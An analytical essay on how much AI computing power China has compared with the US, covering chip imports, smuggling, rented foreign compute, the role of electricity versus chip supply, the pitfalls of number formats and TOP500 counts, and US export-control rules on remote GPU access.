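Erich Grunewald forecast that China would add about 320,000 B300-equivalents of computing power in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected most of it to come from legal imports. Nvidia's H200, which the US had agreed to license for sale to China, would provide about 60% of the total, or about 480,000 H200s by rated arithmetic speed. Ascend chips made in China would provide about 25%, and smuggled chips and Ascends illegally made abroad would provide the rest.

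The imports have fallen short so far. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not explain the halt.

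About 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports as part of its effort to reduce dependence on American technology. That is more H200s than Grunewald's forecast implied for the whole year. The stored chips would need about 1 GW, so a shortage of electricity can't have kept them there.

So American export controls are only part of the reason China is short of chips. In this case Washington had allowed the sales, but the Chinese government held them up. It did so even though, as Feith notes, leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages of computing power. Beijing may be right to accept a shortage now in return for a stronger domestic industry later. But a government that thought AI depended mainly on electricity would have had little reason to leave a gigawatt's worth of chips in a warehouse.

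### Cheap power and expensive chips

The best argument for the importance of Chinese electricity is that its low price makes inefficient chips affordable to run. Weijin Research compares a subsidised Chinese price of about 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour with an American industrial average of 9.1 cents. CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation as the Nvidia system, so at these prices its electricity costs about 1.4 times as much per operation. (Weijin's article also says that China spends "about 140% more electricity" per operation, when it should say about 140% of the American level.) But if Chinese data centres pay only a third of the American price, as a Washington Post calculation suggested, their electricity costs about a quarter less per operation.

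Either way, electricity is a minor part of the cost. Running one H100e of CloudMatrix capacity at full power for four years would cost about $5,100 at the subsidised price. Epoch AI assumed a price of around $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, which is about $40,000 per H100e, and at the price reported in September it is about $74,000. A B300 costs roughly $40,000, or about $16,000 per H100e. Even free electricity would recover only a fraction of the difference. (The comparison is rough, because Huawei has not disclosed the energy efficiency of its Ascend 950 systems.)

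Chinese chips look better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, which matters a lot when a model is generating an answer. The 950DT would match the B300 in bandwidth per dollar at $20,000, but at the September price it provides little more than half as much.

Cheap electricity lets Chinese companies keep running inefficient chips at little extra expense and lowers the cost of serving users, but it doesn't supply the chips themselves.

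### Where electricity limits the United States

New AI chips would use a much larger share of new generating capacity in the US than in China. IFP estimates that the US has about 75% of the world's AI computing power. If the same share of Nvidia's 2026 output goes to American data centres, those chips would total about 17 million H100e and need 19 GW at Blackwell's efficiency. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US to add only about 15 GW a year of net new firm capacity for all its electricity users. The 19 GW is too high to the extent that Nvidia ships the more efficient Rubin chips, but it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Huawei's entire 2026 output would need 2.3 GW at CloudMatrix's efficiency, about a week's worth of the generating plants that China built in 2025.

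Microsoft had chips it couldn't power, and Meta is also short of electricity. According to Weijin Research, Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build far larger clusters if it could secure more energy.

Rui Ma also quotes an estimate by the investment bank Macquarie that AI in China will need power equal to 1–5% of what the country added over the past five years, compared with 50–70% in the US. If Macquarie counted nameplate capacity, the most a plant can produce, these percentages are too low for both countries, because plants like those added in 2025 produce on average only about a fifth of that. AI would then need up to a quarter of the average output of the new plants in China, and could need about three times the average output of those in the US.

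Macquarie's comparison is good evidence about the strain each country's utilities will face. It is weaker evidence about who will lead in AI, since a country with no AI industry would score 0%. Forecasters expect Chinese AI to need little electricity partly because it has few chips.

American developers also face a shortage of chips. IFP reports that every main input to AI chips is severely oversubscribed in 2026, and that some customers have offered double the regular price to secure supply. If power alone limited American developers, they would have little reason to bid up the price of chips they could not turn on. Some American companies are probably short of power, some of chips and some of both, depending on the site and the month. Extra power would quickly raise computing capacity in some parts of the US, but not in China.

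### Testing Watt's Law

Maryam Khan Cope proposed a rule for CSIS that multiplies power by system efficiency and has no term for the number of chips. Cope writes that "power supply, not silicon" now limits how quickly new computing can come online.

The US has about 15 million H100e of AI computing power, if it holds 75% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, which is more than five times China's roughly 2.8 million. Watt's Law wrongly implies that the two countries should have roughly equal computing power, because China has about 2.3 times as much electricity but its domestic systems do about 1/2.3 as much computation per joule as Nvidia's.

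Cope refers to growth in available power, and the rule predicts growth less accurately. The plants that China added in 2025 should produce about ten times as much electricity as those the US added. After the efficiency penalty, the rule predicts more than four times as much new computing power in China as in the US, but Huawei will make less than a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

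Cope could answer that "available" power means power at data centres that have chips to run. The rule would then hold, but only because the definition of power would already include the chip supply.

Watt's Law is the special case of the minimum formula in which P ÷ w is smaller than K. It works well for an American company that has ordered more chips than it can plug in, because the company's computing power then depends on its gigawatts and how efficiently it uses them. It fails as a way of ranking countries whenever one of them is short of chips. Cope acknowledges that China could develop a robust chip supply of its own, which would turn export controls from "hard stops" into "cost taxes". Watt's Law would then apply to both countries.

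### What would make electricity decisive

A large enough jump in China's chip supply would make its electricity supply relevant. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls it "virtually impossible" for Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia, since even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. This calculation seems to start from a very low base, because a hundred times Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100e would be 88 million, nearly four times what Nvidia makes in 2026. CFR's claim fits better with the roughly 115,000 H100e that Huawei could make this year using only Chinese HBM.

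In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese memory makers start 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, so Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. At CloudMatrix's efficiency, those chips would need 31 to 47 GW, close to the 56 GW by which China's average consumption grew in 2025, though newer chips should need less. The US would struggle to connect that much new load in a year on top of its other customers. China has recently been doing so routinely, though mostly for factories and homes. By then China's electricity advantage would matter a great deal, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei would still be well behind Nvidia.

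China could also get there sooner by importing chips. CFR warns that 3 million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would need about 5 GW, which would double the power that China's AI chips draw but add little to the load on its grid. Chip sales are the quickest way to make China's electricity useful, so people who think this electricity will decide the race have a strong reason to oppose sales, though Huang drew the opposite conclusion.

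The other possibility is that construction stalls in the US. Reuters suggests that the electron gap could slow OpenAI and its rivals and give Chinese companies time to catch up in chips. If the US stayed at 15 million H100e and China added only Huawei's 2026 output each year, China would take about 14 years to catch up, or about three if it could also import 3 million H200s a year. A complete halt of even three years is unlikely, because American developers have kept building despite long waits for grid connections. During a halt, they could still increase their computing power by replacing old chips with newer ones.

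## Counting a country's computing power

How short of chips China is depends on how many it has, and published counts differ. Most are in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of arithmetic operations per second. But the same chip has several ratings in that unit, and the highest is almost 60 times the lowest.

### Number formats

Chips store numbers in formats of fixed length, such as FP64 (64 bits) and FP32 (32 bits). Formats with fewer bits hold fewer digits. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compare the difference to writing the same sum as $15,228,349,053.84 or as $15 billion. Scientists who simulate physical systems usually want FP64, because rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. AI models tolerate rounding much better. Developers trained them mostly in FP32 at first, moved to FP16 in the late 2010s, and now seem to be moving to FP8.

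The table gives Nvidia's ratings for one H100 and the totals for 2.2 million of them.

| Format | Significant digits, roughly | One H100, trillion operations per second | 2.2 million H100s, EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 16 | 34 | 75 |
| FP32 | 7 | 67 | 147 |
| FP16 | 3 | 989 | 2,176 |
| FP8 | 1 | 1,979 | 4,354 |

Halving the bits doubles the speed between FP64 and FP32 and between FP16 and FP8. Between FP32 and FP16 the speed rises almost 15-fold, because the H100 has special circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI, and these don't work in full FP32. (They do work in FP64, at 67 trillion operations per second, so a program that consists mostly of matrix multiplication can run twice as fast as the FP64 row suggests.)

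The size of this jump varies between chips. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, is about 8 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, and its A100, from 2020, is about 16 times as fast. So the factor for converting a country's FP32 total into FP16 depends on which chips the country has.

### H100-equivalents

Counting in H100-equivalents (H100e) avoids some of this trouble. The usual method divides a system's rated speed in one number format by the H100's speed in the same format. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, had 198 EFLOPS in FP16 in March 2025, or 200,000 H100e. Summit, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019, had 28,000 chips but only 3.46 EFLOPS, or about 3,500 H100e. Counting each of its chips as one H100 would overstate Summit's computing power eightfold.

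The H100e leaves out memory bandwidth, which matters most for inference. The H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China under US export rules, has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but fast memory. Pilz and colleagues note that it runs some trained models about as well as an H100. A million H20s would count as roughly 150,000 H100e, which is reasonable for training but far too low for some inference.

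It also leaves out the links between chips. On a slow network, the chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for each other's results. Pilz and colleagues still count systems with poor networks, because an owner can upgrade the network for around 10–20% of the system's cost.

Software is harder to correct for. AMD's MI300X has a higher rating than the H100, but SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training because of its software. Pilz and colleagues warn that Chinese chips may also fall short of their ratings because they lack anything as mature as CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips is consistent with this. A count in H100e therefore probably overstates the training capacity of a country that relies on Huawei.

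### China's official totals

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) adds up general-purpose, supercomputing and "intelligent" computing power, the last of which comes from GPUs and other chips suited to AI. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) equates one EFLOPS with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers or 500,000 mainstream server processors. Tianhe-2A had a theoretical peak of about 0.1 EFLOPS in FP64, so five would reach 0.5 EFLOPS in FP64 and about 1 EFLOPS in FP32. The ministry was therefore probably counting in FP32.

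The National Data Administration's *Digital China Development Report (2024)* (2025) lists China's total computing power at the end of 2024 as 280 EFLOPS, labeled FP32. Intelligent computing made up 90 EFLOPS of that, according to China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025).

| Date | "Intelligent" computing, EFLOPS | Format | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | FP32 | – |
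| June 2025 | 788 | FP16 | 0.80 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | FP16 | 1.61 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | FP16 | 2.21 million |

The first row has no H100 conversion because dividing 90 EFLOPS by the H100's FP32 speed gives a misleading 1.3 million H100s, more than the equivalent for June 2025. China's AI chips were a mixture of types, and many probably lose less speed in FP32 than the H100 does.

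Gu (2025), in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, gave the 788 EFLOPS figure for June 2025 without stating the number format. According to a Xinhua dispatch on the National Bureau of Statistics website, the ministry put intelligent computing at 2,185 EFLOPS in FP16 at the end of June 2026, up 177% from a year earlier. Dividing 2,185 by 2.77 gives 789, so the 788 must also be in FP16.

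China's AI computing therefore grew much less in the first half of 2025 than the almost ninefold rise in the published figures suggests. The market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had estimated it at 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024, as Gu reported, and Pilz and colleagues treat IDC's series as an FP16 count. On that basis, it grew by about 63 EFLOPS, or 9%. The change of format accounts for about 635 EFLOPS, or 91%, of the 698 EFLOPS rise in the published figures.

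IDC may not count the same machines as the ministry, but the ministry's own numbers give nearly the same answer. The ministry reported 748 EFLOPS for the first quarter of 2025, so computing power grew about 5% in the second quarter. If it grew at the same rate in the first quarter, the total at the end of 2024 was roughly 710 EFLOPS, and the change of format would explain 89% of the jump.

The Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) nevertheless describes the rise from 90 to 788 EFLOPS as a significant increase. This contradicts its headline, because computing power that had grown by nearly 800% in half a year could not be on course to grow by only 40% over the full year. The headline figure seems to come from IDC's forecast of 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, which is 43% above IDC's figure for 2024.

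A country's total also depends on what is counted. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, published two totals for 2023 in its *Blue Book on Advanced Computing and the Computing Power Development Index (2024)* (2025). The book gives 230 EFLOPS for computing facilities and 435 EFLOPS for equipment, based on six years of server shipments. Both are defensible, but comparing the lower total for one year with the higher one for the next would overstate growth.

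The figures since June 2025 share a format, but the one for intelligent computing still doubled in the second half of 2025, to 1,590 EFLOPS. *Report: China's intelligent computing power ranks second in the world* (Gao, 2026) gives this figure as FP16. The increase equals about 810,000 H100s, almost as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026, and it came in a year when Nvidia's official exports to China had paused. Some of it may come from chips that owners bought earlier and switched on late, or from chips by smaller Chinese designers. The ministry may also have counted more facilities than before, so the doubling is weak evidence of how many new chips China obtained.

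### What 2,185 EFLOPS amounts to

Dividing 2,185 EFLOPS by the H100's FP16 speed gives about 2.2 million H100s:

2.185 × 10²¹ ÷ 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁶

Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is more than twice the AI computing power that the Chinese government counted in the whole country six months later. China's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). If that figure is also in FP16, it equals 9.9 million H100s, about half of what the world had at the end of 2025.

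The official total also combines many separate sites. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each, and the rest of its chips were in smaller ones. At the end of 2025, a national platform could schedule work on 110 EFLOPS, according to Global Times, about 7% of the intelligent computing China reported. A developer training a frontier model needs many chips in one place or a few well-connected ones, so many small sites are less useful to it than their combined capacity suggests. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reported the ministry's overall utilisation rate of 71.4% next to the total, but that rate covers computing facilities of every kind.

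### What the TOP500 list leaves out

The United States publishes no official total, so journalists and researchers often use the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers published twice a year since 1993. Owners submit results from LINPACK, a benchmark that measures how fast a machine solves a large set of linear equations in FP64. The scores are measured speeds, while China's official totals seem to add up theoretical speeds. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the list, reached 2.198 EFLOPS, about 80% of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

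Companies have little reason to take part. Running the benchmark ties up a machine and its engineers when both could be earning money, and publishing the result shows competitors how much computing power the company has. Microsoft's Eagle is an exception, and it ranked seventh in June 2026. Colossus isn't among the leaders, although its 200,000 chips have a theoretical FP64 speed of at least 6.8 EFLOPS, about two and a half times LineShine's.

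Chinese owners stopped submitting new machines to the TOP500 list in 2022. Pilz and colleagues presume they wanted to avoid scrutiny and US sanctions, since Washington had put several Chinese supercomputing centres and suppliers on a trade blacklist. Older Chinese systems then dropped off the list as faster ones from other countries arrived. China went from 63 systems to 46 between one edition and the next, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains Top Spot* (June 2025). The Chinese system LineShine made a surprise debut a year later. By November 2026 China had the fastest machine in the world but only 18 systems on the list, compared with 163 for the US, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

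That edition of the list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to new hardware going to AI data centres. The list is therefore becoming a worse guide to AI computing as that computing grows.

An FP64 ranking can also put the machines it includes in the wrong order for AI. LineShine uses only general-purpose processors, while El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has AI-capable accelerators. LineShine scores higher on LINPACK, with 2.198 EFLOPS to El Capitan's 1.809. On a version of the test that does much of the work in shorter number formats, El Capitan scores 16.7 EFLOPS and LineShine 7.92. Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar LINPACK scores, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast in FP8.

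### Three comparisons that mix the counts

In the spring of 2026 MIIT reported 1,882 EFLOPS of AI computing power. The South China Morning Post calculated that this was more than 6,000 times the total for China's machines on the TOP500, in an article that The Star ran as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. Dividing 1,882 by 6,000 gives about 0.3 EFLOPS, the combined LINPACK score of the few, mostly old machines that China still had on the list.

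The article acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable and that the TOP500 is often seen as an underestimate. It estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would be 120–230 EFLOPS in the number format the TOP500 uses. It divides by 8 to 16, which is about right for converting FP16 to FP32 on Nvidia's older chips. But the TOP500 uses FP64, which many AI chips run even more slowly or not at all, so the adjusted figure may be too high. Even after this adjustment, a gap of 400 to 700 times remains, mainly because of machines that nobody submitted to the list.

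The US has a similar gap, although the headline presents it as a finding about China. The roughly 15 million H100e in the US would provide about 14,800 EFLOPS in FP16, while its three fastest machines on the list add up to 4.2 EFLOPS. If all its other listed machines together matched those three, the estimated total would still be almost 1,800 times the listed total. A few months later, LineShine joined the list and raised China's listed total about eightfold. This cut China's gap to under 1,000 times but barely changed how much AI computing power the country had.

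The Strategist made a mistake in the opposite direction. It described China's target of more than 200 EFLOPS by 2023 as "equivalent to the capacity of the world's fastest supercomputer, El Capitan". El Capitan's score on the list is 1.809 EFLOPS, so the target is about 110 times higher. Even in FP16, El Capitan has 22% of Colossus's speed by Pilz and colleagues' figures, or about 44 EFLOPS, which is still far below 200. By MIIT's own rule of thumb, 200 EFLOPS equals 100 million server processors, which no single machine comes near. A reader who took the article literally would think that all of China's data centres together matched one American laboratory's computer.

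In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) used the TOP500 "as a proxy for national compute capacity". They added up the benchmark results of 56 countries and found that countries with more computing capacity produce more breakthrough papers combining AI with supercomputers. The proxy is more reasonable for studying scientific research than for ranking AI developers, because university scientists do use the kind of machine on the list. But they count papers from 2017 to 2024, and for the last few of those years the list had stopped recording new Chinese machines. The list also misses the cloud computing that many researchers rent.

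Their main result doesn't depend on the proxy. They used the acknowledgements to identify papers that relied on supercomputers, and found that papers using both AI and supercomputers were more likely to introduce new terms that later researchers adopted. But the proxy understates China's capacity in a period when AI was advancing quickly. Pilz and colleagues, whom they cite, are a better source on the distribution of AI supercomputers.

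### A census of AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues tried to count the machines that the TOP500 list leaves out. They define an AI supercomputer as a system on a single campus that has chips suited to training AI and, when it started running, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They searched the web in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025 and used a language model to pick out the names of systems. They then checked the results by hand, and two Chinese-language analysts ran separate searches. The main dataset has about 500 systems from 2019 onwards. The researchers calculated country shares from 470 systems, including some older ones, after dropping planned machines and likely duplicates.

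In March 2025 the US hosted about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China about 15%, measured in FP16. These shares have become the standard figures in the debate, but the researchers estimate that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes 43% of Meta's H100s, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for China. China's share in the dataset was around 40% at the start of 2022, and the researchers are unsure whether the later fall reflects a real change or gaps in the data.

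The shares are reliable only if the dataset covers a similar fraction of each country's capacity. Pilz and colleagues checked the Chinese side against IDC's totals and found coverage of 10–20% in every year from 2020 to 2024, about the same as their estimate for the US. But coverage could still differ within that range. If the dataset covered 10% of American and 20% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio of American to Chinese capacity would be 9.6 to 1. If the coverage were the other way round, it would be 2.4 to 1.

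The choice of unit also changes the ratio. Pilz and colleagues give these totals for March 2025:

| | FP16 operations per second | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 110,000 |
| Ratio | 4.8 to 1 | 7.7 to 1 |

Their text describes the American total as almost nine times China's, which matches neither ratio.

The two ratios differ because of how H100e is calculated here. Each system's speed in the shortest format its chips support, down to 8 bits, is divided by the H100's speed in FP8. An H100 counts as one H100e, as it would if both speeds were in FP16. A system that supports only FP16 gets half the count it would get if both speeds were in FP16, because its speed is divided by the H100's FP8 speed, which is twice the H100's FP16 speed.

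This lowered China's total the most. China's 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second would equal about 190,000 H100e if FP16 were used throughout, but the count is 110,000, or 57% as much. The American total falls only from 920,000 to 850,000. If all the systems that got full credit double their speed in FP8, about 85% of China's computing power in the dataset got half credit, compared with about 15% of America's.

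Penalizing the Chinese systems for having no FP8 figure makes sense if they use older chips that lack FP8, since those chips are less useful to a developer who trains in that format. But Chinese announcements often leave out the type of chip or the number format, so the researchers may have had only one speed to work with. In that case the missing FP8 figure is a gap in the data, and 4.8 to 1 is the better estimate.

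### Counting from chip sales

Epoch AI estimates the sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips, then divides the chips among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' reports. This method does not require finding individual data centres. By this count, Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%.

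The gap between 15% and 5% has several causes. The census describes March 2025, and the sales count describes the end of that year, after tighter US controls had interrupted Nvidia's exports to China. The sales count also includes almost 4 million H100e of Google's TPUs, nearly all of which the census missed, and this lowers the share of every country except the United States. It leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Huawei is the only Chinese chip designer it includes.

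If China has just over 5% of the world's roughly 20 million H100e, it has a little over 1 million. China's official figure for the same date is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s, or 8% of the world total. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million would be 14%. The highest of these counts is almost three times the lowest. The US has 15 million H100e, so its lead over China is between 5 to 1 and 15 to 1, depending on the count.

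## Where chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Estimates of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 range from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100e, partly because of error and partly because they measure different things. A country's "share" can mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, the chips its companies can use (including rented ones), or the chips its developers use to build frontier models.

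For most American chips, the country where they are located, the owner's country and the user's country are the same. They differ for the cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. They also differ for Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI announced in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 is to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it.

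| Chips | Where they stand | Owner's country | User's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's cluster for ByteDance | Malaysia | United States | China |
| Stargate UAE, if G42 buys the chips | United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates | United States |
| 15,000 Nvidia B200s that Tencent rents from a Japanese cloud company | Japan | Japan | China |
| 600,000 H200s awaiting Beijing's approval | Hong Kong | unclear | none yet |

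The electricity argument holds only if a country's AI companies run their chips on that country's power. ByteDance's chips in Johor run on Malaysian power, so surplus electricity in Inner Mongolia cannot supply them, and OpenAI's chips in Abu Dhabi will not need a connection to the American grid.

The table can't show what the chips are used for. ByteDance could use the Johor cluster to rank TikTok videos, run a chatbot or train its next model, and only training would add much to the capability of Chinese models.

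Two similar percentages are easy to confuse because one counts chips by location and the other by owner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The 72% includes American sites owned by other companies, such as xAI, while the 71% includes chips that the five companies keep abroad.

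About 9–10% of the world's AI computing power is in China, roughly twice the 5% that Chinese customers own in Epoch AI's sales count. In that count, Chinese customers own roughly 1 million of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The count leaves out about 660,000 smuggled H100e and 200,000 from Chinese designers other than Huawei, which bring the total to 1.9 million.

### Smuggled chips

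The 660,000 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how much computing power reached China by the end of 2025 in violation of US export controls. Its 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Chips that China imported legally or made itself totaled about 1.2 million H100e by the same estimate, so smuggled chips made up about a third of the total at the median, a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end.

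Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled to China. One traces chips as they leave legitimate suppliers, starting from allegations in indictments and news investigations that add up to about 280,000 H100e. Two cases account for nine tenths of that total. US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI then reduces the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and divides by the share of smuggling that is detected. The median result is 530,000 H100e.

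The result depends most on the detection rate, which is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same cases would imply about 1.3 million H100e at a detection rate of 10%, but only about 170,000 at 80%.

The other method starts from the black market inside China. It multiplies the number of dealers in 2024 (between 38 and 150, mostly inferred from journalists' reports) by the number of chips each sells in a year (anywhere from about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

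Epoch AI averages the simulated results of the two methods, giving more weight to the diversion cases. The combined interval is narrower than either method's own, which would be justified only if the two methods' errors were independent. But the methods share some cases, and Epoch AI acknowledges that servers seen on the black market may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

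Trade statistics give some support from outside the model. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e through Malaysia alone.

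Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) make a later, larger claim in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Assuming that figure includes cooling and other overhead, it equals about 0.9 million H100e if the chips are all H100s and 1.4 million if they are all Blackwells. It may also include chips that arrived in 2026, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's median.

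### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and use over the internet. This was legal as of May, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). By then, Alibaba and ByteDance had trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and Chinese customers had reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years. Tencent's Japanese rental contract was worth $1.2 billion.

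No one outside the cloud companies knows how much US compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the total between about 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound starts from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million, subtracting what American frontier developers use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the smaller owners brings it down to 9 million.

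The 9 million is therefore the total available for anyone to rent, and China would have it only if Chinese companies had rented every one of those chips. King thinks the lower figure, the sum of reported contracts, is probably close to the truth. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, simulated the total from known projects plus an allowance for undiscovered ones and got about 1 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest source of uncertainty in his estimate is the Johor cluster.

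Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because of latency (the delay in sending data). But delays between the chips in a cluster are what slow training, and the engineers' distance from the cluster hardly matters. ByteDance and Alibaba have also trained models in Southeast Asia, which counts against Zakaria's view. Latency is a fair objection only to treating the million chips as a single pool, because chips in Johor, Japan and Europe can't easily work on one model together.

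### Two estimates of 2.8 million

The rented chips are the largest part of ChinaTalk's estimate of everything that Chinese companies could use in early 2026.

| Source of chips | Median, H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
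| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is 1.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or 9% of the world's 20 million. That agrees with Epoch AI's location share and is not far above China's official figure of 1.6 million for the end of 2025. The counts therefore disagree less than they seem to. Chinese customers openly own about 1 million H100e, between 1.6 and 1.9 million are in China, and Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million. Only the chips in China need Chinese electricity, so the range of 1.6 to 1.9 million is the right one for estimating their load on the grid.

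A day after Zakaria's article, ChinaTalk published a second estimate by Nick Corvino, who had worked separately and also arrived at 2.8 million. (Corvino's article rounds Zakaria's total to 2.7 million.) Instead of counting chips, Corvino estimated how many it would take to do the work that Chinese AI companies do:

1. Answering users, ranking videos, surveillance and similar tasks need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working nonstop.
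2. Deployed chips do useful work about 55% of the time, so those tasks need about 431,000.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year, which implies a dedicated pool of 128,000 chips. The pool and the 431,000 add up to about 558,000.
4. Only 20% of all the chips that China has bought are working at any moment. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The agreement between the two estimates is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the total depends heavily on the 20% figure. Corvino considers 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Almost any chip count Zakaria could reasonably have reached would have fallen in that range.

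Step 4 also seems to count some idle time twice. The 20% is the share of chips working at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips. On average, the equivalent of 237,000 chips are serving users and about 34,000 are training (298 million hours spread over the year's 8,760). Dividing their sum by 20% gives about 1.4 million. Part of the 55% may describe chips that are busy but waiting for data from memory. Those chips would count as working, so a consistent answer is between 1.4 and 2.8 million.

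Some parts of the total rest on little evidence, such as ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling. Before the Supermicro case became public, the simulation put smuggling in 2025 at 240,000 H100e, and that one case raised the estimate to 312,000.

### Licensing the user

American export controls have also distinguished between where chips are, who owns them and who uses them. The October 2022 controls applied to location, restricting shipments to China. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) reminded exporters that they also need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others.

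On 19 November 2026 a new BIS rule also restricted remote access to GPUs. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule applies worldwide, whatever the nationality of the data centre's owner.

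"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 of the newer B300s. Tencent's Japanese contract is about 50 times the threshold. The threshold also covers groups of data centres that share work over a network, so a cloud company can't avoid it by splitting one customer's chips between linked sites.

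Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file reports. An American cloud company that files reports can therefore keep adding chips in Johor without a licence, but it needs one to add them for ByteDance.

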